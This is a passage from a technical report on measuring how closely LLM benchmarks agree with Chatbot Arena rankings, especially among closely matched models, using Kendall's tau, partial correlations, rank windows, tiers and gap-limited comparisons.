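The Open LLM Leaderboard is the exception in the matrix. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, used it to rank such models by their average score on several automatic tests, including MMLU. The leaderboard's tau with Arena is 0.36, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.60 by the same approximation, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why it is lower than MMLU's 0.76.

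Perlitz and colleagues don't explain the low figure, but it has two likely causes. The leaderboard covered only open models, so it left out GPT-4 and Claude, which narrowed the range of model strength. Developers of small models also competed for places on it and may have tuned their models to its tests. Paech noticed that Llama 2 70B averaged only 1.4% higher than a fine-tuned model a tenth of its size on four tests that the leaderboard used. Random noise is a less likely cause, because the leaderboard agreed well with MMLU (0.81) and AGIEval (0.78).

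SimBench is a weaker exception. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how groups of people had answered questions in surveys and psychological experiments. For eight models, the scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with Arena, 0.94 with MMLU-Pro and 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. The scores followed MMLU-Pro, an exam, more closely than Arena's human votes, even though SimBench is a test about people. With only eight models, though, the 95% interval for the correlation with Arena runs from about 0.01 to 0.94, so the result is compatible with almost any positive relation, including a very strong one.

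A test of common sense provides much clearer evidence against the idea that nearly any test agrees with Arena when the models differ widely. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, collected judgements from 2,046 people on 4,407 statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". A model scored well if it agreed with the majority and correctly predicted what most people would think. The 35 models ranged from one with 80 million parameters to GPT-5. For the 24 that had Arena scores, the Pearson correlation between the common sense and Arena scores was 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.57.

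That interval excludes anything near 0.9, so having too few models doesn't fully explain the result. Within a family, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a common-sense score 8.6 percentage points higher. This relation did not hold between families. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, scored 80.4%, almost the same as GPT-4, while Claude 3 Sonnet scored 61.6%. Scores on the test are therefore only weakly related to general strength when the models come from different developers.

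### Size, compute and other simple baselines

Arena scores can be partly predicted from a model's basic characteristics, without any test. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted their own scores to Arena's votes and compared them with the computation used to train each model. Across 27 models the correlation was 0.77, so training compute alone accounted for 59% of the variance in scores. The scores were less closely related to parameter count.

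Paech's table provides similar evidence. Ten of its open models have their parameter counts in their names, from ChatGLM 6B to Llama 2 70B, and their Arena scores range from 810 to 1,092. The logarithm of the parameter count correlates with those scores at about 0.50. Two of the models with 12 or 13 billion parameters, Dolly and Llama 2 13B, are 202 points apart, so size leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained.

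*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) provides more recent figures for parameter count, from outside Arena. It had people score models' answers to questions about literature and language. Across 17 models, parameter count had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with average score, but the sizes of the proprietary models were estimates. Among the 14 models with disclosed sizes, the correlation was not statistically significant.

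Nobody seems to have published a correlation between Arena scores and either release date or price. A forum post, *What is LMArena actually measuring*, argues that scores on the text leaderboard have risen linearly over time. Arena scores probably correlate substantially with release date, since *The Price of Intelligence* found a high correlation between release date and its capability index, but the correlation for Arena may be higher or lower.

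The length of a model's answers is a poor predictor of its Arena ranking. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a chat benchmark built from real users' requests, included average length as a baseline. Across 14 models with Arena scores from 980 to 1,251, length had a Spearman correlation of 0.38 and a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with Arena's results on hard English prompts. On the same models, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 for Arena-Hard and 0.98 for WildBench's main score.

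Answer length agrees poorly with Arena here because it depends little on a model's general strength. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B wrote answers of almost the same average length (2,965 and 2,983 characters), but Llama 3 came fifth on the WildBench leaderboard and Llama 2 came 33rd.

Formatting correlates with ratings more strongly than length does, at least on the French voting site Compar:IA. Across 116 models, *What Wins a Vote?* found a Spearman correlation of 0.67 between a model's rating and its average use of bold text, lists and headings. A short script could count these without checking whether the answers were right, so a very simple measure can reach a correlation in the high 0.60s. The figure doesn't show how much of the agreement is scale confounding, because formatting may sway voters directly as well as reflect general strength.

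### Reading a correlation against a baseline

When models differ widely in strength, most broad tests of knowledge or reasoning correlate clearly and positively with Arena, and the best of them come close to the chat benchmarks. But the common-sense test and answer length show that not every measure does, so "nearly any test" is an overstatement. A pooled correlation of 0.7 isn't impressive, since training compute does as well. A correlation of 0.95 is higher than an average test achieves, but a good exam can also reach it.

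A fixed threshold can't solve this, because the correlation that an exam would reach changes with the set of models. Perlitz and colleagues propose counting a benchmark as agreeing with a reference if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks against the same reference. For the six tests in the table above, the average tau is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so the threshold is 0.52. MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and AGIEval would all pass. The rule can pick out tests that agree unusually little with Arena, but not whether a test measures anything beyond general strength.

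A stricter comparison would check whether the new benchmark correlates better with Arena than a general capability index does on the same models. Epoch AI's ECI would suit this purpose because it includes only benchmarks scored between 0 and 1. That excludes Elo-style ratings such as WebDev Arena's, so ECI's agreement with Arena would not be built in. Developers could estimate the uncertainty in the difference between the two correlations by resampling the models many times and recalculating it. If the benchmark does no better than the index, its correlation is no reason to think it captures anything specific about what voters prefer.

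Arena's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with Compar:IA's over 49 models. Two tests that use no votes came close. ECI reached 0.72 over 38 models, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75 over 32. The sets of models aren't identical, so the comparison is only approximate. It suggests that Arena's correlation is weak evidence of similar tastes among the two sites' voters, and that a chat benchmark with a correlation of 0.75 with Compar:IA would have shown almost nothing beyond general capability.

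Developers should also report the partial correlation with Arena, holding the index fixed. Paech's table has enough data to try this on a small scale, using MMLU in place of a proper index. When MMLU is held fixed, EQ-Bench's correlation with Arena drops from 0.94 to −0.29 over the ten models with all the scores. MT-Bench's correlation falls only from 0.99 to 0.88 over 14 models. The 95% intervals run from about −0.80 to 0.46 for EQ-Bench and from 0.64 to 0.96 for MT-Bench.

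MT-Bench therefore shows signs of predicting votes beyond what MMLU predicts, and EQ-Bench doesn't. This doesn't prove that MT-Bench measures preference, because a single exam measures general strength imperfectly and MT-Bench may cover parts of it that MMLU misses. That explanation would be less plausible if MT-Bench still predicted votes after controlling for an index built from many benchmarks.

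## How can the comparison be restricted to closely matched models?

A capability index can show whether a benchmark adds anything to a plain measure of strength. Researchers can also compare only models that are close in strength and check whether the benchmark still ranks them in the same order as Arena. They have done this by keeping only the best models, taking groups of neighbours in the ranking, or counting only pairs with similar scores. They can also adjust for strength statistically or compare only models built from the same base. Some of these methods leave larger differences in strength than one might expect.

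### Fourteen models as an example

Lin and colleagues published a table in which fourteen models have scores on Arena, Arena-Hard and length-controlled AlpacaEval. The Arena scores come from votes on hard English prompts and date from May 2024. The calculations below were made for this report from the 2024 data. Only the two coefficients for all fourteen models also appear in the paper.

| Arena rank | Model | Arena score | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard rank |
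|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1,251 | 82.6 | 1 |
| 2 | Claude 3 Opus | 1,232 | 60.4 | 2 |
| 3 | Llama 3 70B | 1,213 | 41.1 | 4 |
| 4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,187 | 46.8 | 3 |
| 5 | Mistral Large | 1,158 | 37.7 | 5 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B | 1,144 | 20.6 | 9 |
| 7 | Qwen1.5 72B | 1,143 | 36.1 | 6 |
| 8 | Mixtral 8x7B | 1,114 | 23.4 | 8 |
| 9 | DBRX | 1,106 | 23.9 | 7 |
| 10 | Tulu 2 70B | 1,099 | 15.0 | 10 |
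| 11 | Llama 2 70B | 1,070 | 11.6 | 11 |
| 12 | Gemma 7B | 1,047 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 13 | Llama 2 7B | 1,012 | 4.6 | 13 |
| 14 | Gemma 2B | 980 | 3.0 | 14 |

Fourteen models make 91 pairs, and the two rankings disagree on five. Arena-Hard ranks Claude 3 Sonnet above Llama 3 70B, and DBRX above Mixtral 8x7B. It also ranks Qwen1.5 72B, Mixtral 8x7B and DBRX above Llama 3 8B. Kendall's tau is therefore (86 − 5)/91, or 0.89. The squared differences in rank add up to 16, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.965. Both figures match the paper.

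We can split the model pairs at an Arena score difference of 50 points, where the better model wins about 57% of the votes. Arena-Hard agrees with Arena on all 64 pairs with a larger difference. The other 27 pairs contain all five disagreements, so their tau is (22 − 5)/27, or 0.63.

When there are no ties, tau is an average over pairs in which each concordant pair counts as +1 and each discordant pair as −1. The overall tau is therefore the average of the two groups' taus, weighted by the number of pairs in each:

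$$\tau = \frac{n_{\text{close}}\,\tau_{\text{close}} + n_{\text{wide}}\,\tau_{\text{wide}}}{n_{\text{close}} + n_{\text{wide}}} = \frac{27 \times 0.63 + 64 \times 1}{91} = 0.89$$

The wide pairs make up 70% of all pairs. A benchmark that ordered all of them correctly but did no better than chance on the 27 close pairs would still have a tau of 0.70. A developer could also raise tau by adding weak models, without any improvement on the close pairs. One more model, far below the rest in both rankings, would add fourteen easy pairs and bring tau to 0.90.

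### The top k models

The simplest restriction is to sort the models by their human scores, keep the best *k*, and recompute the correlation. Machine translation researchers did this before chat benchmarks existed. They had a similar problem because they relied on automatic metrics such as BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human translation, and justified these metrics by their correlation with human ratings.

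*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) describes a test from the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation. The conference organisers computed Pearson's correlation between metrics and human ratings for all the competing systems, then recomputed it as they removed the worst systems one by one until four were left. For seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the set shrank and was zero or negative for the last four systems.

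*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) applies the same kind of test to automatic summaries and reports that agreement between metrics and human judgments fell among the top systems on some datasets but stayed high on others.

Lin and colleagues calculated correlations over all fourteen chat models and also tested the top six separately. They reasoned that future models will mostly compete with the current leaders, so a benchmark's accuracy near the top matters most. The main advantage of this method is that it drops obsolete models and keeps the ones a developer is likely to be comparing.

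However, choosing *k* doesn't limit how far apart the models are. The top six in the table run from GPT-4 Turbo at 1,251 to Llama 3 8B at 1,144, a range of 107 points, so the first should beat the sixth about 65% of the time. Seven of their fifteen pairs are more than 50 points apart, and only one pair is in the wrong order, so tau is 0.87, almost as high as for the full set. The top fifteen on the November 2026 leaderboard were within 34 points of one another. A top-fifteen test there would be much stricter than a top-six test in 2024, so a developer who reports a top-*k* result should also give the range of Arena scores.

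The method also discards most of the data. Going from fourteen models to six reduces the number of pairs from 91 to 15.

Mathur and colleagues recommend a milder step, which is to remove only systems that are far better or worse than the rest. Their rule measures each system's distance from the median human score, $s$, in units that extreme scores barely affect:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \text{median}(s)}{1.483 \times \text{median}\,|s - \text{median}(s)|}$$

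"Tangled up in BLEU" drops any translation system whose human score is far from the median, with a $z$ above 2.5 or below −2.5. For English to German, this removed two of 22 systems. The correlation of one metric, YiSi-2, with human scores then fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so all of its apparent agreement with people came from those two systems.

The rule would remove none of the fourteen chat models, although their Arena scores span 271 points. Their median score is 1,128.5 and the denominator of $z$ is about 87 points, so even the most extreme model, Gemma 2B, has a $z$ of only −1.7. The rule can remove a few stragglers, but it can't narrow a set of models whose scores are spread evenly over a wide range.

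### Windows of adjacent ranks

Lowering *k* in a top-*k* test makes the set of systems both stronger and smaller. To separate these two effects, Mathur and colleagues used a rolling window. They computed the correlation for the four lowest-ranked systems, moved up by one rank, and repeated this until they reached the top four. They did the same with windows of eight. Because the window size stays fixed, a metric that is particularly bad at judging strong systems should do worse as the window moves up.

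Mathur and colleagues found no such pattern. For German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 on the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. They suggest that correlations are low when systems are close together, wherever they are in the ranking, and that chance has a large effect in sets this small.

Perlitz and colleagues applied windows to language model benchmarks by comparing groups of models with adjacent ranks, taken from anywhere in the ranking, with random groups of the same size. Because the group sizes match, lower average agreement for the adjacent groups has to come from how close the models are. Perlitz and colleagues recommend that developers report agreement for windows of several sizes, such as 5, 10 and 20 models, and average over windows when there are enough models.

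The fourteen models make nine windows of six:

| Arena ranks | Range of Arena scores | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 107 | 0.87 |
| 2–7 | 89 | 0.73 |
| 3–8 | 99 | 0.60 |
| 4–9 | 81 | 0.47 |
| 5–10 | 59 | 0.47 |
| 6–11 | 74 | 0.47 |
| 7–12 | 96 | 0.87 |
| 8–13 | 102 | 0.87 |
| 9–14 | 126 | 1.00 |

The average tau is 0.70. For random sets of six models, the average would be 0.89, the same as the overall tau, because every pair of models appears in the same number of possible sets. The Spearman correlation is 0.60 for the models ranked 4 to 9, compared with 0.965 for all fourteen.

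The three narrowest windows have the lowest tau and the widest has the highest. This shows a weakness of the method, which fixes the number of models in a window but not the range of their scores. A window of six models can span 59 points or 126. The windows also overlap, so models in the middle of the ranking count more than those at either end. Llama 3 8B, which is involved in three of the five disagreements, is in six of the nine windows, while GPT-4 Turbo is in only one.

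### Strength tiers

A developer can instead divide the models into tiers, such as strong, medium and weak, and compare them only within a tier. To get a single figure, add up the concordant pairs $C_t$ and discordant pairs $D_t$ from each tier $t$:

$$\tau_{\text{tiers}} = \frac{\sum_t (C_t - D_t)}{\sum_t (C_t + D_t)}$$

This uses all the models and counts no pair twice. It also suits a buyer who has already decided on a price range and only needs to choose a model within it.

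WildBench provides ready-made tiers, although Lin and colleagues didn't use them to test agreement with Arena. It compares every model with three reference models of different strength, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. Models that beat Claude 3 Haiku form the top tier, those that beat only Llama 2 70B form the middle tier, and the rest form the bottom tier. If we put Llama 2 70B itself in the bottom tier, the fourteen models split into groups of five, five and four. Tau is 0.80 in the top tier, 0.40 in the middle and 1.00 at the bottom. Pooled over the 26 within-tier pairs, it is 0.69.

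The drawback is that tiers can separate closely matched models. Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 72B are one Arena point apart, closer than any other pair, but they fall in different tiers, so the calculation excludes that pair. Meanwhile, the top tier includes both GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen1.5 72B, which are 108 points apart. Narrower tiers would reduce the differences within each tier but separate more close pairs.

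The score used to set the tiers also matters. WildBench's tiers depend on a model judge, and if that judge has the same biases as Arena-Hard's, it could sort models in a way that hides the mistakes both judges make. Tiers based on Arena scores or an independent capability index would avoid this problem.

### Gap-limited Kendall's tau

Selecting pairs of models instead of individual models avoids the problem of edges. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) proposed this in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* for programs that summarize news articles. The usual metric in that field is ROUGE, which counts the words or phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person.

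Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers and found that new systems improved on earlier ones by an average of 0.5 ROUGE points. But the sets of systems used to validate ROUGE contained groups around 5 points apart, and researchers counted the correct ordering of those groups as evidence that ROUGE works.

They therefore computed Kendall's tau only over pairs whose ROUGE scores differed by between $\ell$ and $u$. With $\ell = 0$ and $u = 0.5$, the statistic covers the kind of improvement that papers normally report. Raising $\ell$ would show how reliable larger improvements are.

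Deutsch and colleagues tried this on two datasets, one with 16 systems and one with 25, in which people had rated 100 summaries from each system. ROUGE's tau was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on the other over all pairs, but only 0.08 and 0.0 over pairs within half a point. The tau of a newer metric, BERTScore, fell from 0.77 to 0.42 on the smaller dataset when they kept only the closest fifth of the pairs. They caution that there were few close pairs and the human ratings may not have been precise enough to order them correctly.

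Gao and colleagues adapted the method to chat benchmarks, under the name "controllable Kendall's tau". The calculation has three steps. It first takes the set of pairs whose Arena scores $R$ differ by no more than a threshold $u$:

$$P_u = \{(i,k) : |R_i - R_k| \le u,\ i \ne k\}$$

It then keeps only those pairs whose 95% confidence intervals on Arena do not overlap:

$$Q = \{(i,k) : \text{CI}(R_i) \cap \text{CI}(R_k) = \varnothing,\ i \ne k\}$$

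Finally, it computes tau over the pairs that are in both sets:

$$\tau_u = \frac{C_u - D_u}{\sqrt{(N_u + T_{A,u})(N_u + T_{H,u})}}$$

Here $C_u$ and $D_u$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, $N_u$ is their sum, and $T_{A,u}$ and $T_{H,u}$ are the numbers of ties in the benchmark's and Arena's rankings. Two models with the same Arena score always have overlapping intervals, so $T_{H,u}$ should be zero. If the benchmark has no ties either, the formula reduces to $(C_u - D_u)/N_u$.

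Gao and colleagues set the threshold to keep the closest 5% of pairs, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and plotted tau at each step. This shows how quickly agreement falls as the models get closer and avoids relying on one arbitrary threshold. Their eighteen models make 153 pairs, so the smallest set has no more than eight pairs.

For the fourteen models in the table, without the step that removes overlapping intervals, the results are:

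| Largest Arena gap | Pairs | Disagreements | Gap-limited tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 8 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 30 points | 14 | 4 | 0.43 |
| 40 points | 20 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 50 points | 27 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 100 points | 54 | 5 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 91 | 5 | 0.89 |

This method controls the difference in Arena scores directly and can use models from every part of the ranking. But few pairs remain at low thresholds, and those pairs are not independent. Removing Llama 3 8B raises the tau for pairs within 50 points from 0.63 to 0.81, because that model accounts for three of the five disagreements.

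#### Excluding pairs that Arena cannot separate

If there are too few Arena votes to show which of two models is better, a benchmark that ranks them in the opposite order isn't necessarily wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore exclude pairs whose confidence intervals overlap. In November 2026, this rule would have excluded Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, but kept Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 4.6, whose intervals were 11 points apart.

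The rule can change the result considerably. The WildBench table doesn't give confidence intervals, but suppose every Arena score in it had an interval of ±5 points. The rule would then exclude the three pairs that are up to 10 points apart. Arena-Hard disagrees with Arena on two of them, so the tau for pairs within 50 points would rise from 0.63 to 0.75.

The overlap rule is also stricter than a normal significance test. If two scores have independent errors with the same standard error $s$, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the scores are $2 \times 1.96s$, or $3.92s$, apart. A direct test of the difference requires a gap of only $1.96\sqrt{2}\,s$, or $2.77s$. With intervals of ±5 points, the overlap rule requires a gap of 10 points and the direct test about 7. Mixtral 8x7B and DBRX are 8 points apart, so the overlap rule would exclude them even though their difference would be significant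 under a direct test. The direct test would therefore keep more of the close pairs that the method is meant to examine.

#### Which score should define the gap?

Deutsch and colleagues limit the gap in the automatic score, which shows whether people would agree that a model scoring, say, two points higher is better. This is what a developer who has just run a benchmark wants to know, since they see only the automatic score. Gao and colleagues instead limit the gap in the human score, which tests whether a benchmark can put two models in the right order when people rate them almost equally.

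The two versions select different pairs. In the table, 20 pairs are within 40 Arena points, and 20 are within 10 Arena-Hard points. Tau is 0.50 for the pairs close on Arena and 0.60 for those close on Arena-Hard.

Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 72B account for the difference in the number of disagreements. They are one point apart on Arena but 15.5 points apart on Arena-Hard, so only Gao and colleagues' version counts them as close. Qwen1.5 72B scores higher on Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and WildBench. It may be the stronger model in general, with Llama 3 8B scoring about as well on Arena because voters like its style. Or the three benchmarks' judges, all versions of GPT-4, may share a bias.

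### Partial correlation

The methods so far leave out models or pairs. A partial correlation keeps all of them and subtracts the part of each score that a measure of strength can predict. Let $R$ be the Arena score, $X$ the benchmark score and $S$ the measure of strength. Fit a straight line that predicts $R$ from $S$, and another that predicts $X$ from $S$. Then correlate what is left over, that is, how far each model is above or below the two lines. The result follows directly from the three ordinary correlations:

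$$r_{RX \cdot S} = \frac{r_{RX} - r_{RS}\,r_{XS}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{RS}^2)(1 - r_{XS}^2)}}$$

For the invented benchmarks A and B in the broad set, A correlates with Arena at 0.9788, and B correlates with both Arena and A at 0.9594. Holding B fixed gives the 0.73 mentioned earlier:

$$\frac{0.9788 - 0.9594^2}{1 - 0.9594^2} = \frac{0.0584}{0.0796} = 0.73$$

Benchmarks can correlate because strong models tend to be strong at many tasks, and also because the benchmarks may measure the same quality. Perlitz and colleagues warn against confusing these two reasons. A partial correlation is meant to remove the first effect and keep the second. How well this works depends on how well $S$ measures strength.

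Suppose a third benchmark is just like B, measuring only general strength, with noise of 15 points that is independent of B's. It has nothing in common with Arena except strength, so their partial correlation would be zero if we could hold strength itself fixed. When we hold B fixed instead, the partial correlation is 0.36, because B is noisy and doesn't capture all the variation in strength. With a more precise index, with noise of only 5 points, it falls to 0.06. A positive partial correlation is therefore not enough to show that a benchmark measures preference, unless the index is very precise.

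The index should exclude Arena scores and the benchmark itself. It is also best to exclude other chat benchmarks, because they may share the preference-specific part, and the subtraction would then remove some of the agreement the test is meant to measure.

The logarithm of the parameter count is a poor substitute, even though it requires no testing, because developers of proprietary models rarely disclose the count and it is a poor measure of strength. Eight of the fourteen models have a plain parameter count in their names, excluding Mixtral 8x7B, whose size depends on how one counts its parts. Across those eight, the Pearson correlation between Arena and Arena-Hard is 0.93, and holding the logarithm of size fixed lowers it only to 0.88.

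That small drop doesn't mean that strength was unimportant, because adjusting for size leaves other differences in strength in the data. Llama 3 70B is 143 Arena points above Llama 2 70B, and even Llama 3 8B is 74 points above it. These differences still raise the correlation.

The partial correlation formula removes only straight-line relationships, so its result can be misleading when a benchmark's scores level off among strong models. Applying the formula to ranks helps, but doesn't fully solve this. When strength explains most of the variation in both scores, little variation remains and much of it is noise, even though the calculation keeps all the models.

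### Models that share a base

A base model is the result of the main stage of training, before fine-tuning turns it into a chat assistant. Many teams can fine-tune the same openly released base in different ways. Comparing only those versions requires no capability index and holds several causes of strength exactly constant: the model's size, its design, and the data and computation used to train the base.

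Developers often run chat benchmarks to compare versions fine-tuned from one base, so Gao and colleagues name this as an important use. Agreement can be computed by grouping the models by base, counting concordant and discordant pairs only within each group, and combining the counts with the formula for tiers.

The method doesn't hold general strength constant, because fine-tuning changes strength as well as style. To separate the two, a developer would still need an exam or a capability index.

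The greater difficulty is finding enough data. Only one of the 91 pairs in the table clearly shares a base model: Tulu 2 70B and Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 70B. Tulu is 29 points ahead on Arena and also leads on Arena-Hard, 15.0 to 11.6, but one pair is too few to support any conclusion about the benchmark.

Arena has not tested every version of a model. WildBench also includes a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers fine-tuned with SimPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This version scored 33.8 on Arena-Hard and 44.7 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, while Meta's own version scored 20.6 and 22.9. But the table has no Arena score for the SimPO version, so we can't check whether voters would have seen an improvement of that size.

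Someone would have to collect votes on closely matched models. For summarization, Deutsch and colleagues recommend that researchers ask people to compare similar systems directly rather than rate many systems of very different quality. For chat models, that would mean showing voters responses from two models fine-tuned from the same base side by side, and collecting enough votes to tell which one they prefer.

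## What happened to agreement when only similar models were compared?

Agreement with Arena usually fell, sometimes by a lot, when researchers compared only models of similar strength. WildBench seems to be an exception, but its result comes from six models that spanned more than 100 Arena points.

### Neighbours in the ranking

Perlitz and colleagues took Arena's top 15, 10 and 5 models and computed Kendall's tau between Arena and each of AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The result depended on how many models they kept. Benchmarks that agreed well over a wide range of models often agreed poorly on the few at the top, and different benchmarks almost never ranked the top three models in the same order.

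Five models are too few to measure agreement between two rankings accurately. They form only ten pairs, so each pair that switches order changes tau by 0.2. When Perlitz and colleagues drew small sets of models at random, the standard deviation of tau across sets approached 0.25. The three sets also overlap, since the top five models are also in the top ten and top fifteen.

Perlitz and colleagues compared groups of models adjacent in the ranking with random groups of the same size, from 5 to 20 models. They measured agreement as tau averaged over all pairs of benchmarks. Agreement was lower for adjacent models than for random ones, and the difference grew as the groups got smaller. Five adjacent models are closer in strength than a random five, which usually includes both strong and weak models. Twenty adjacent models cover much more of the ranking, so they differ less from a random twenty.

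This is good evidence that closeness in strength itself lowers agreement. It doesn't show how much a chat benchmark's agreement with Arena drops, though, because most of the benchmark pairs in the average don't include Arena. Some pairs also agree partly because their scores overlap. For example, the Open LLM Leaderboard's score includes MMLU, and the comparison includes both.

Perlitz and colleagues also split the models into three tiers by strength. The average tau between benchmarks was just under 0.5 in the bottom tier, below 0.2 in the middle and around 0.3 at the top. On average, two benchmarks therefore ranked almost 75% of model pairs in the same order in the bottom tier, under 60% in the middle and about 65% at the top. Agreement was lowest in the middle tier, although the paper's caption describes a decline towards the top.

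The spacing between models' scores may explain this better than their rank. Mathur and colleagues suggested the same explanation for translation systems. The weakest models' benchmark scores varied much more than those in the other tiers, which makes these models easier to put in order. Scores were closer together in the middle tier than in the top tier, where new models were still arriving. Perlitz and colleagues themselves warn against drawing strong conclusions from the tiers, and at most suggest leaving old models out of such comparisons.

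### Pairs with a small Arena gap

Gao and colleagues tested agreement with Arena directly, using the gap-limited Kendall's tau. Their eighteen models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to Vicuna-33B and the small model Starling 7B. They used Arena scores from 30 July 2024 and answers other researchers had collected for the prompts of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Twelve language models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, served as judges. Each judge graded single answers from 0 to 9 and compared answers in pairs.

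Over all eighteen models, the strong judges agreed well with Arena. When the judge simply chose the better of two answers, the results were:

| Judge | Tau on AlpacaEval prompts | Tau on Arena-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.07 | 0.18 |

As Gao and colleagues limited the comparison to pairs of models with smaller and smaller gaps in Arena score, agreement fell sharply for almost every combination of judge, prompts and verdict type. For example, with GPT-4o judging answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, agreement, measured by tau, dropped by 0.25 for pairs about 40 Arena points apart. That was roughly the gap between Qwen1.5 72B and GPT-4-0314, and it implies that the better model wins about 56% of the time.

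If tau started near the 0.75 in the table, it fell to about 0.50 for close pairs. The automatic ranking would then match Arena on about 75% of the close pairs, compared with 87% of all pairs. The starting point is approximate because the table includes pairs whose Arena intervals overlap, while the gap-limited version excludes them. Switching from a choice between two answers to a five-grade verdict, with the same judge and prompts, lowered tau by about as much, from 0.75 to 0.50 over the full set.

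*Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj, 2025) lists Arena scores for eleven of the eighteen models. Of the 55 pairs these models form, 27 are no more than 40 points apart. If about half of all the pairs were this close and had a tau of 0.50, the other half would need a tau of almost exactly 1 for the overall tau to be 0.75. Nearly all the mistakes would then involve models within 40 points of each other. This is a rough check, because the scores come from a different date and cover only some of the models. But Arena-Hard showed the same pattern in the fourteen-model example, where it made no mistakes on pairs more than 50 points apart.

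Gao and colleagues dropped pairs that Arena could not separate, so the fall in agreement is not just a result of counting pairs whose true order was unknown. However, few pairs remain at the smallest gaps, and the 25-point figure applies to only one combination of judge and prompts. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024.

### Clusters of weak, medium and strong models

Ramaswamy and colleagues studied an unusual predictor of a model's Arena score, which is how consistently the model judges answers, not how good its own answers are. They took 2,800 pairs of answers that 35 models had given to Arena visitors' prompts, and asked 24 models, some of them among the 35, to pick the better answer in each pair. The pairs came from 140 matchups, each between two models on at least 20 prompts.

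If a judge prefers model $i$ to model $j$ in a share $p_{ij}$ of their contests, with ties counting as half, the variance of its choices in that matchup is $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$. This is largest, at 0.25, when the judge picks each model equally often. The consistency score averages the variance over matchups, weighted by the number of contests, and rescales it:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - 4 \times \text{average of } p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})$$

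A judge that always favours the same model within a matchup scores 1, and one that picks at random scores close to 0. The actual scores ranged from 0.093 for Vicuna 13B to 0.257 for Llama 3.1 405B. A judge that favoured the same model 74% of the time in every matchup would score 0.23.

Across the 24 judges, consistency had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with Arena score. Ramaswamy and colleagues then noticed three rough clusters in the plot and calculated the correlation within each. It was 0.74 for the weak models, 0.76 for the middle ones and 0.12 for the strong ones.

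They describe the clusters by their consistency scores, but the grouping seems to follow Arena score. Sorting the models by Arena score and dividing them into groups of six, eight and ten gives correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.12, almost exactly the published values. On that division, the clusters look like this:

| Cluster | Models | Arena scores | Published correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
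| Weak | 6 | 1,008–1,091 | 0.74 | −0.18 to 0.97 |
| Middle | 8 | 1,109–1,190 | 0.76 | 0.12 to 0.95 |
| Strong | 10 | 1,206–1,315 | 0.12 | −0.55 to 0.70 |
| All | 24 | 1,008–1,315 | 0.91 | 0.80 to 0.96 |

The intervals use the usual large-sample approximation, which is crude for groups this small. They are so wide that agreement may not differ between the three clusters. A standard test of the difference between 0.76 and 0.12 gives a p-value of about 0.14, so chance could explain it.

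It is much clearer that most of the 0.91 correlation comes from differences between clusters. If we subtract each cluster's average from its members' scores, the correlation across all 24 models falls to 0.52. Differences between the three cluster averages account for 93% of the covariance. This resembles the invented example of old and new models, except that here some agreement remains within the groups.

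The strong cluster's low correlation is not due to an especially narrow range of scores. The cluster spans 109 Arena points, more than either of the others. The standard deviation is between 28 and 29 points in all three clusters, compared with 90 over the full set, so the range-restriction formula predicts a correlation of about 0.57 in each. The strong cluster's actual correlation is far below that, while the other two are above it.

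The 0.12 could be due to chance, or it could arise because consistency stops rising among strong judges. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 65 Arena points apart, but their consistency scores are 0.222 and 0.223. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the measure can't distinguish between top models, but they note that the clusters are small and Arena scores are uncertain.

The choice of matchups also affected the result. Using only the ten with the largest Arena gaps, all at least 160 points, still gave a correlation of 0.88. Ramaswamy and colleagues explain that strong judges can recognize the better model in such matchups, while weak judges can't reliably. When two models are close, no judge separates them well, so those matchups are of little use for comparing judges.

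### WildBench's top six

Lin and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. WildBench has two scores. WB-Reward comes from its comparisons with three reference models, and WB-Score from grading each answer separately from 1 to 10. For both, the correlation with Arena was slightly higher among the top six of the fourteen models than over the whole set:

| Score | Pearson, all fourteen | Pearson, top six | Top-six pairs in the wrong order |
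|---|---|---|---|
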